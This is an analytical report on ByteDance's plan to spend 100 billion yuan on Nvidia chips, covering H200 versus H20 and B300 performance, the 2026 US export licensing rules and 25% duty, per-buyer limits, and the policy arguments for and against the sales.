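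By May, ByteDance could fit 100 billion yuan of Nvidia chips into its budget with little difficulty, and money was no longer the main limit on what it could buy from Nvidia. If it spent 200 billion yuan in total and still needed 75 billion for items other than processors, it could pay Nvidia 100 billion and have 25 billion left for Chinese chips. A total of 470 billion would leave ample room. However, the shares in the table assume that ByteDance kept the 100 billion for Nvidia as the total grew. The sources did not say this, and the larger share for Chinese chips suggests that its priorities had changed.

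### How ByteDance compares with other companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest up to $725 billion in 2026, according to 鞭牛士, or about $180 billion each on average. Even ByteDance's highest figure, $70 billion, is slightly less than a tenth of that total, and the original 160 billion yuan is about 3%. In May, Asia Tech Review listed separate forecasts of $200 billion for Amazon, $185 billion for Alphabet and $115 to $135 billion for Meta.

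The American companies' spending was also growing fast. The Financial Times had put their combined spending for 2025 at more than $300 billion, so $725 billion would be up to 2.4 times as much. To keep pace, ByteDance would have to go from $25 billion to about $60 billion. With its December budget it would have fallen much further behind, which may help explain why it began to discuss such a large increase.

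ByteDance is the biggest spender in China. In 2025 it spent more than either Alibaba ($19 billion) or Tencent ($12 billion), according to Asia Tech Review. But Alibaba's investment rose from 86 to 126 billion yuan in the financial year that ended in March 2026, and Tencent's nearly tripled to 53 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. At that rate, Tencent would spend 212 billion yuan in a year, about as much as ByteDance was planning in early May. ByteDance would keep a clear lead only if it spent close to the amounts it was discussing later that month.

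*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. The total excludes ByteDance because it is not listed. If ByteDance spent $70 billion, it would invest about half as much as the 13 companies combined.

ByteDance may also find such spending easier to sustain than its Chinese rivals would. One of its investors told the Financial Times that a private company has more freedom to invest aggressively and plan for the long term, though an investor has an interest in saying so. The companies' finances offer some support for this view. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all had negative cash flows by November 2026, according to Stan, while ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of the year.

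## Which Nvidia chips could the money buy, and how many?

At the end of 2025, the H200 was the only powerful Nvidia chip that ByteDance could hope to buy for its data centres in China. At the prices reported then, 100 billion yuan would buy 530,000 to 715,000 H200s. Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, and other Chinese companies wanted them too.

### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

The H20 was Nvidia's main product for China until the US stopped its sale there in April 2025. The US later agreed to allow sales again, but China blocked imports. The B300 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation, which the US did not let Nvidia sell to China at all.

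The table below compares the three chips. The H20's speed and memory come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, and the H200's from Nvidia's product page. Nvidia gives the B300's speed and memory size as totals for eight chips, and a datasheet from Nvidia (2025) does the same for bandwidth, so the table shows one-eighth of each total.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 |
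|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper, weakened | Hopper | Blackwell |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 296 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | about 260 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | about 8 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | 15,840 | about 54,000 |

Nvidia's page lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, twice the figure shown here. That number assumes "sparsity", which means developers have set half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip half the multiplications. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) compares the 3,958 figure with the H20's speed without sparsity and concludes that the H200 is 13 times as fast. When neither speed assumes sparsity, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast.

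TPP, the measure used in US export rules, is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using whichever number format gives the highest result. For the H200 that is 1,979 times 8, or roughly the 15,840 given in Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025). The B300 scores highest with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot calculate with directly. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security considers licences for China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, but the B300 exceeds them.

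### Why bandwidth matters for answers and speed for training

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes two stages in how a language model answers a question. The model first processes the whole question at once, at a speed usually limited by the chip's arithmetic speed. It then produces the answer one token at a time, at a speed limited mostly by how quickly data arrives from memory.

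A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce one token for one user. An H20, which reads 4.0 terabytes a second, can do this about 57 times a second, and an H200 about 69 times. The arithmetic for each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, which even the H20 could do more than 2,000 times a second. With a single user, the H20 therefore leaves over 97% of its arithmetic capacity idle, and the H200's much faster arithmetic is almost useless.

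Operators avoid this waste by serving many users together, since one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. In this example, an H20 would reach its maximum computing speed at about 37 users and an H200 at about 206. The chip also has to store data about each user's conversation. With the model loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes of memory left for this and the H200 has 71. A busy chatbot can therefore gain much more than 20% from using the H200, although its bandwidth is only 20% higher.

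The H20 was still a good chip for inference. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, expected it to run language models over 20% faster than the H100, an earlier Hopper chip with the H200's arithmetic speed but less memory. In *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), ByteDance engineers used the H20's high memory bandwidth to run the part of a model that processes the earlier conversation. They ran much of the remaining arithmetic on L40S chips, which have less memory but offer cheap computing power.

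Training is different because the computer processes large batches of text at once. Each parameter it fetches from memory is used in thousands of calculations, so the arithmetic units stay busy and their speed determines how long training takes. If ByteDance could train a model on 10,000 H200s, it would need about 67,000 H20s to finish in the same time. The larger cluster would also need far more cables and power, and would have far more parts that could fail.

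An eight-chip H200 module was expected to cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for the earlier H20 module, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). For 25% more money, ByteDance would get 20% more bandwidth, 47% more memory and 6.7 times the arithmetic speed. The H20 was slightly better value for bandwidth alone, but for training, the H200 offered more than five times as much computing per yuan. Chinese companies could already buy domestic chips that rivalled the H20, but none that equalled the H200.

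### How much ByteDance would lose without Blackwell

A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H200, but it also costs more, so ByteDance could make up much of the difference by buying more H200s. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that a Chinese company could match a Blackwell training cluster with H200s by spending about 50% more. On that estimate, a 100 billion yuan H200 cluster would match a Blackwell cluster costing about 67 billion yuan.

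This assumes that both clusters train with 8-bit numbers. If American companies learned to train large models with 4-bit numbers, the H200 cluster would offer only about 20% as much computing per dollar as the Blackwell cluster, and the gap would become very expensive to close.

Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 for inference. The Institute for Progress argues that most of this comes from favourable test conditions. It divides the 30 by 2 because Nvidia let only the Blackwell chips use 4-bit numbers, by 3.5 because the Hopper chips had slower links between them, and by 2.5 because the Hopper chips cost less. That leaves Blackwell about 1.7 times better for the same money, although its advantage could reach 5 times for some large models that have to respond quickly. The think tank was arguing that H200 exports would help China a great deal, so it had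 some reason to emphasise the chip's strengths.

Measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis broadly support it. Its *DeepSeek R1 B300 vs H200* compares the two chips running a large Chinese language model. When each user received 50 tokens a second, a B300 produced 3.7 times as many tokens as an H200, and a million tokens cost $0.11 on the B300 and $0.21 on the H200. At 128 tokens a second per user, the B300 produced only 1.6 times as many, and the H200 was cheaper, at $0.54 per million against $0.63. To respond that quickly, a chip has to serve fewer users at once, which makes memory bandwidth the main limit again. The B300 has about 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth, close to the 1.6-fold difference in output.

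ByteDance could therefore do serious training and inference with H200s. It would need more chips, buildings and electricity than an American competitor for the same work, but using a chip that is a generation old would not rule out any kind of model.

### The trial order and the price of an H200

The Standard reported that ByteDance's trial order of 20,000 H200s would cost $400 million, or about $20,000 each, and depended on approval of the sales. The chips would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers.

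ByteDance's trial order was small compared with the 100 billion yuan plan, but it would take between a quarter and a half of Nvidia's initial shipments to China. Nvidia expected those shipments to total 5,000 to 10,000 modules, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to TrendForce.

On 31 December, nine days after the Financial Times report, Reuters gave a higher price of around $27,000 a chip. This is consistent with the module price of 1.5 million yuan for eight chips, or about $26,800 each. Unofficial sellers were charging over 1.75 million yuan for a module, or more than $31,000 a chip. Nvidia's price would vary with order size and each customer's terms, so ByteDance would not necessarily pay either $20,000 or $27,000.

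A US government fee might explain the gap. President Trump had agreed to the sales on condition that the government received 25% of the money. To keep $20,000 from each chip after paying that share, Nvidia would have to charge about $26,700, which is very close to the Reuters price. TechInsights thought Nvidia might be able to pass the fee on to its customers. But this explanation is a guess based on the arithmetic, and the Financial Times' sources may have had an early or approximate price.

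### Two million orders and 700,000 chips

ByteDance would have to compete for the chips. Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, mostly for the big internet groups. At $27,000 each, two million chips would cost $54 billion, slightly more than TechInsights' estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion for Chinese demand.

About 100,000 of the 700,000 chips in Nvidia's stock were combined with an Nvidia processor in a single unit, and Nvidia planned to offer these to Chinese customers too. To supply the other 1.3 million, Nvidia asked TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer, to make more. Work was expected to begin in the second quarter of 2026, and production would take over three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers*. Most of the additional chips therefore could not arrive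 before the second half of the year, even if both governments approved every sale. Making the older H200 also took factory capacity and fast memory that Nvidia also needed for its newer chips, which it could sell freely elsewhere.

The two million figure may overstate what the companies needed. When a product is scarce, buyers often order more than they want, hoping to get enough. Nvidia's demand for full payment in advance would make over-ordering expensive. Chinese regulators had also asked some companies to pause their orders while the regulators decided how many domestic chips to require with each H200.

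### Converting 100 billion yuan into chips

If ByteDance spent the whole $14.3 billion on H200s, as Tom's Hardware understood the plan, it could buy 715,000 at $20,000 each or about 530,000 at $27,000.

These totals leave out the cost of servers and networking, which even the price of an eight-chip module does not include. The last column of the table below assumes they take a third of the money, but this is only a rough guide because the true share would depend on the cluster's design.

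| Price | Approximate price per chip | H200s for 100 billion yuan | H200s if servers and networking take a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, trial order | $20,000 | 715,000 | 477,000 |
| Reuters, single chip | $27,000 | 530,000 | 353,000 |
| Reuters, eight-chip module | $26,800 | 533,000 | 356,000 |
| Reuters, unofficial sellers | $31,250 | 457,000 | 305,000 |

The third column is probably closer to the South China Morning Post's report, which described the money as spending on Nvidia chips. ByteDance would then have to pay for servers and networks from the rest of its budget. These would add another 50 billion yuan if they cost half as much as the chips, as the table assumes. At 700 watts each, 530,000 H200 chips alone would draw about 370 megawatts at full load, before cooling.

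At $20,000 each, the money would buy 715,000 chips, which was unrealistic for the first half of 2026 because it exceeded Nvidia's whole stock. Even 530,000 would take three quarters of that stock and make up about a quarter of all reported Chinese orders. US licences later ruled out both totals by limiting each buyer to 75,000 chips, or 100,000 according to the Financial Times. Only about 10,000 had reached ByteDance when The Next Web published *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

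### How the purchase compares with national computing capacity

Researchers often compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by the H100's. An H200 counts as one H100 because the two differ only in memory.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned roughly 25%, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 20 million and a Chinese total of a little over one million. ByteDance's purchase would have added 50% to 70% of that Chinese total in a single year.

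ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the Chinese total much higher, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It counts more Chinese chipmakers than Epoch AI does and, unlike Epoch AI, includes smuggled chips (about 450,000 H100-equivalents) and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (roughly one million). The purchase would equal 19% to 26% of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk's estimate for legally bought foreign chips, about 460,000 H100-equivalents since 2020, is firmer because it rests largely on public companies' sales. By that estimate, ByteDance alone would have bought more legal foreign computing power in one year than the whole country had in the previous six.

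This measure overstates how useful the H200 would be for inference, because it ignores memory. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance's 530,000 H200s would have 2.4 times the arithmetic speed of all those H20s combined, but less than half their memory bandwidth. The purchase would have increased China's capacity to train models far more than its capacity to run them for users.

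American companies were working on a larger scale. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The 100 billion yuan would have bought ByteDance 40% to 54% of the capacity OpenAI added in 2025.

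## What did US export rules allow ByteDance to buy?

By May 2026, ByteDance had US permission to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. One of its subsidiaries had permission to buy another 75,000 chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. At the $20,000 per chip the Financial Times reported, all 75,000 H200s would cost $1.5 billion, about a tenth of the 100 billion yuan plan. Until December 2025, the US had normally refused to let chips this powerful go to China.

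### From the first controls to the H200

Until 2022 ByteDance could buy Nvidia's best AI chips much as an American company could. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China (BIS, 2022). It also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories.

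The first controls applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of its best Hopper chip but had slower links. ByteDance could buy it without a licence. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and judging chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). It said in the Federal Register (2023) that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

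In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia stopped counting on Chinese sales in its forecasts. In July Nvidia said it would apply to resume those sales and that US officials had assured it of quick approval, according to Wccftech. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 was a powerful chip that had helped companies such as DeepSeek rise, and the committee wrote to the Commerce Department about the chip on 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's MI308, according to The Next Web.

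In May 2025 the Trump administration loosened the controls for most other countries by ceasing to enforce a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It kept the requirement for China and for Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at Covington & Burling.

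On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the money from the sales. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping, China's president, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same terms applied to similar chips from AMD and Intel. The post did not change the regulations, so Nvidia still needed a licence for every Chinese buyer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had to set out how it would decide on applications.

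### How the January 2026 rule works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. BIS had previously reviewed applications to export certain chips to China, including the H200, under a "presumption of denial", which meant that it would refuse them unless the applicant had an exceptional reason. The rule changed this to case-by-case review, which gave Chinese buyers a real chance of getting an H200 but did not guarantee approval. BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year.

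The H200 is well below the rule's ceilings, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also gives as an example, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 based on AMD's published speed. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip for China just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20, and export it under this rule.

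The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and an application to ship them directly from there to Beijing would still face a presumption of denial. An application to send H200s to a data centre that ByteDance owned in a third country would face the same presumption, so on paper ByteDance could get a licence for H200s more easily in China than elsewhere.

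BIS also required that, for each chip model, the total TPP sent to China and Macau not exceed half of the total the company has shipped for use in the United States since the model went on sale. Nvidia may therefore send one H200 to China for every two it has shipped to American users. This limit covers all Chinese buyers together. For ByteDance alone to receive the 530,000 H200s that 100 billion yuan would buy at $27,000 each, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.06 million to American users. The two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered would require four million American shipments. The limit was unlikely to rise much during 2026, because American customers were by then mostly buying the newer Blackwell chips.

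Two further conditions protect American buyers. Nvidia must certify that its exports will neither delay any American order for its advanced chips nor use factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could probably meet both conditions with the 700,000 H200s it already had in stock. Newly made H200s were harder to justify because they competed with Blackwell for factory capacity. Even so, Huang told investors in March that Nvidia had restarted H200 production to fill Chinese orders, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

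An independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample instead of every chip, and it confirms that the processing speed, memory and links match those in the application. The test could catch a company that shipped a stronger chip under the H200's name.

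### What Nvidia had to promise about ByteDance

The rule's most difficult conditions for ByteDance concern who would use the chips. Nvidia has to certify that they are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that nobody on the main US sanctions and export blacklists is involved in the sale. It must also describe the physical security of the buyer's site and submit the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures, which are the buyer's checks on who its own customers are. BIS wants these checks because a military laboratory could rent time on an H200 over the internet.

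If the buyer rents out computing power, Nvidia must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are there. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, serves mainly Chinese companies, so if it rented out the H200s, almost every customer using them would have to be on the list. Cloud customers change every day, so ByteDance might find it simpler to keep the chips for its own apps and models.

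A cloud company that buys the chips also needs BIS's agreement before it gives the parameters of a model trained on them to any user not named in the licence. Read literally, this would prevent ByteDance from releasing an open model trained on its licensed H200s, since anyone could download the parameters.

Nvidia has to make all these certifications, although ByteDance would run the data centres and choose the customers. Nvidia would therefore be answerable to the US government for conduct it could not observe, which explains much of the dispute that held up the ByteDance licence.

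### How the US government collects its 25%

The government collects the 25% fee through an import duty, not through the January rule, even though the chips are on their way out of the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably one reason it uses an import duty.

Trump imposed the duty on 14 January in a White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. From the next day, importers of certain advanced chips had to pay 25% of the chips' value. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses. Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, said the duty would apply to chips "transshipped through the United States to other foreign countries", according to Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds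 Chip Tariff*.

For an H200 that ByteDance orders, TSMC would make the chip in Taiwan. Nvidia would then bring it into the United States, where the export rule requires a test, and pay the duty on arrival. After the laboratory tests the shipment, Nvidia would send it to China. Companies that import goods and export them again can often claim the duty back, but the proclamation rules out such refunds. JD Supra's legal analysis *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the same sequence, and Flanagan and colleagues also expect the chips to incur the duty when they arrive for testing. Many people saw the test mainly as a way to collect the fee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*.

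Customs officers charge a duty on the chip's value at import, whereas Trump had announced a share of sales. The duty on an H200 valued at $20,000 is $5,000, so ByteDance would pay $25,000 if Nvidia passed on the full amount. If the government instead took a quarter of the final price, Nvidia would need to charge about $26,700 to keep $20,000. The duty on 75,000 chips valued at $20,000 each would raise $375 million.

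### ByteDance's licences

In the licence records behind the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the ByteDance application is dated 9 December 2025, one day after Trump's announcement and five weeks before the rule that set out the conditions.

On 3 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a US national security review was holding up all H200 sales to China. Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what terms, according to Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (2026). The next day Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the US had told Nvidia about two weeks earlier that it would approve the licence for sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the terms. The person said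 the disputed terms included officials' draft of the Know Your Customer requirement.

Nvidia gave Reuters a different explanation. It said that Know Your Customer checks were important but "not the issue", and that it could not accept or reject conditions on its own because its customers would have to comply with them. It added that the conditions had to be "commercially practical". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nvidia could agree to the checks in principle and still refuse to certify terms that ByteDance might be unable or unwilling to carry out.

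This kind of disagreement can take weeks to settle, because several departments have to agree on a licence. A former Commerce official told Reuters that Commerce normally sends its proposed conditions to the State, Defense and Energy departments first. Once they agree, the applicant sees the terms and may suggest changes, which go back to all the departments for approval.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that the terms for Nvidia's chip sales to China were detailed, that the State Department had helped to write them and that Nvidia had to live with them, as Lahiri reported in *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls* (2026). Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the US had approved small amounts of H200s for customers in China but that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them, as Ma reported in *Nvidia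 secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (2026).

On 2 March, Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that US officials were considering a limit for each company. By mid-May, the US had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report cited by The Next Web. The companies included ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, and distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Nvidia had not yet delivered any of the chips.

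### What the House records added

Until November 2026, almost everything publicly known about these licences came from unnamed people. The Commerce Department keeps licence records confidential, but the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks explains that under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 it must hand them over if the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks. By July the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licence records public on 19 November.

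The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. Companies applied to send 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The table combines the ByteDance entries with figures from Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved |
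|---|---|
| ByteDance, Nvidia chips | 75,000 |
| ByteDance subsidiary, AMD chips | 75,000 |
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All Chinese buyers | 879,868 |

ByteDance and its subsidiary together accounted for 17% of the approved total. Tencent was the only other buyer in the table with as large a share. Neither the approved total nor the ByteDance entries show how many chips arrived.

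Bloomberg's sources had said in March that AMD's MI325 chips would count towards each company's limit of 75,000. Under that rule, the Nvidia licence alone would have used up ByteDance's allowance. Since the group had permission for 150,000 chips, including AMD's, BIS must have either left AMD's chips out of the limit or applied the limit separately to each legal entity. Tencent's total of 150,000, which includes subsidiaries, fits either explanation.

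The Financial Times later reported a limit of 100,000 chips per company. The Next Web found no other source for that number and no record of a change. The House records support a limit of 75,000 for ByteDance, but they end in May, before the Financial Times report, so BIS may have raised the limit in between.

Each of these limits would cover only a small part of the plan, as the table below shows. The percentages are shares of 100 billion yuan, or $14.3 billion at the December 2025 exchange rate. The last row assumes that AMD's chips cost as much as Nvidia's.

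| Permitted purchase | At $20,000 a chip | At $27,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 H200s | $1.5 billion (10%) | $2.0 billion (14%) |
| 100,000 H200s | $2.0 billion (14%) | $2.7 billion (19%) |
| 75,000 H200s and 75,000 AMD chips | $3.0 billion (21%) | $4.1 billion (28%) |

ByteDance could not have spent 100 billion yuan on 75,000 H200s unless each cost about $190,000. To get more Nvidia hardware for its Chinese data centres, it would have to buy weaker products. Still, 75,000 H200s would fill 9,375 eight-chip servers, and the total is almost four times the trial order of December 2025. ByteDance could train a very large model on them. The limit would mostly affect how many such models it could train at once and how much computing power remained for its users.

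### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales made an economic argument and a strategic one. The economic argument is that American companies and the US government earn money from chips that are no longer Nvidia's best. When Trump signed the proclamation, he pointed out that Nvidia had two better product lines, Blackwell and Rubin, but called the H200 "a very good chip" that people wanted. Nvidia applauded the decision, according to ARY News' *Trump strikes 25% tariff on Nvidia’s H200 AI chips bound for China* (2026).

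Kress said Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the duty applied to the full amount, the government received about $600 million. TechInsights had estimated Chinese demand for the H200 at $40 billion to $50 billion, so the sales were far smaller than supporters could have hoped.

The strategic argument for allowing sales is that China's AI companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang argued more forcefully in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200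 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The dependence comes partly from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because ByteDance's engineers have less reason to move their code to Chinese chips while the company can still buy Nvidia's.

The sales could also slow Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Every H200 that ByteDance bought might replace an order for a Chinese chip, leaving Huawei with less money and fewer demanding customers to help it improve. Nvidia used the same reasoning in its February statement on the ByteDance licence, when it warned that impractical conditions would push the market towards "foreign alternatives". Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but the argument may still be right.

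Beijing's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence on whether H200 imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick said in May that China's central government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted their investment to go to domestic industry. If Lutnick was right, Chinese officials also believed that the imports would hurt companies like Huawei. But the same evidence weakens the case for allowing the exports, since the US can't keep China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in. ByteDance might be happy to stay with Nvidia, but it also needed Beijing's approval.

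### The case against selling

The oldest objection to the sales is that they could help China's military. BIS relied on this concern for its 2022 and 2023 controls, and critics said the danger remained. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that the sales were a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Mast argued that AI chips already affect fighting in Iran and Ukraine, and that the US needs to be confident that exported chips don't reach China's military.

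The administration responded by pointing to the customer checks. Critics have some grounds for doubting those checks, since the House records show approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr notes that some were added to the list only after their licences were approved. The list restricts defence contracts and does not by itself stop a company from buying chips, so BIS did not necessarily break its own rule. ByteDance was not among the four companies.

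The checks also depend on up-to-date blacklists. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in July that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. None of this shows that a licensed H200 served the Chinese military, but Nvidia delivered so few in the first half of 2026 that the year is weak evidence of whether the checks work.

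Critics also objected that purely civilian developers would gain computing power. Witnesses at the January hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could speed up its progress, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Mast said at the hearing that China would probably overtake the US if Nvidia could sell its chips freely. This objection matters more for ByteDance than the military one, because a licence that worked as intended would still help it compete with American AI companies.

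Estimates of Chinese companies' computing power support this argument. If nearly all the approved chips were as fast as the H200, delivering them would have added about 80% to the computing power that Epoch AI estimated these companies owned at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate of what they owned was higher, which would make the increase about 31%. Supporters could reply that Chinese companies would still be using older chips, and that American companies were adding new ones much faster. That reply is stronger for a single licence of 75,000 chips than for all the approved chips together.

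In April, Mast and Rick Crawford (2026), chair of the House Intelligence Committee, said after a classified briefing that export controls had strengthened America's advantage in AI. They said China was trying to get around the controls through smuggling, remote access and copying American models. Both already favoured strict controls, and outsiders can't check evidence from a classified briefing.

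Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that American start-ups and universities were waiting for AI chips while Nvidia prepared to sell to Chinese technology giants (The National, 2026). The January rule addresses this by forbidding exports that would delay American orders, but BIS relies on Nvidia's own certifications and data to check this. An H200 from existing stock also takes much less supply away from American customers than one that needs new factory capacity.

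Opponents in both parties tried to limit the president's freedom to approve such sales. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2, with one member voting present, for Mast's bill, which would require licences for certain chips, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would weaken Trump's ability to strengthen the US position against China, ArcaMax reported.

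By November the administration was tightening the rules again, including for overseas data centres. On 17 November, two days before Mast released the records, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its next forecast. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

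## Why did so few H200s reach ByteDance in 2026?

ByteDance had received only about 10,000 H200s by early September 2026, although its US licence allowed 75,000. From May onwards the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It had steered companies away from Nvidia's weaker chips in 2025, and in 2026 it allowed them only small numbers of H200s.

### Beijing's pressure in 2025

The US began licensing sales of the H20 in July 2025. At the end of that month the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied there were any. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November regulators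 had also blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

Nvidia's sales show how effective this pressure was. A few Chinese customers had US licences by August 2025, but Nvidia had sold no H20s in China in the quarter that had just ended, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet. VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls, reported sales of about $50 million, which is between 1% and 2.5% of what Nvidia had said it could ship.

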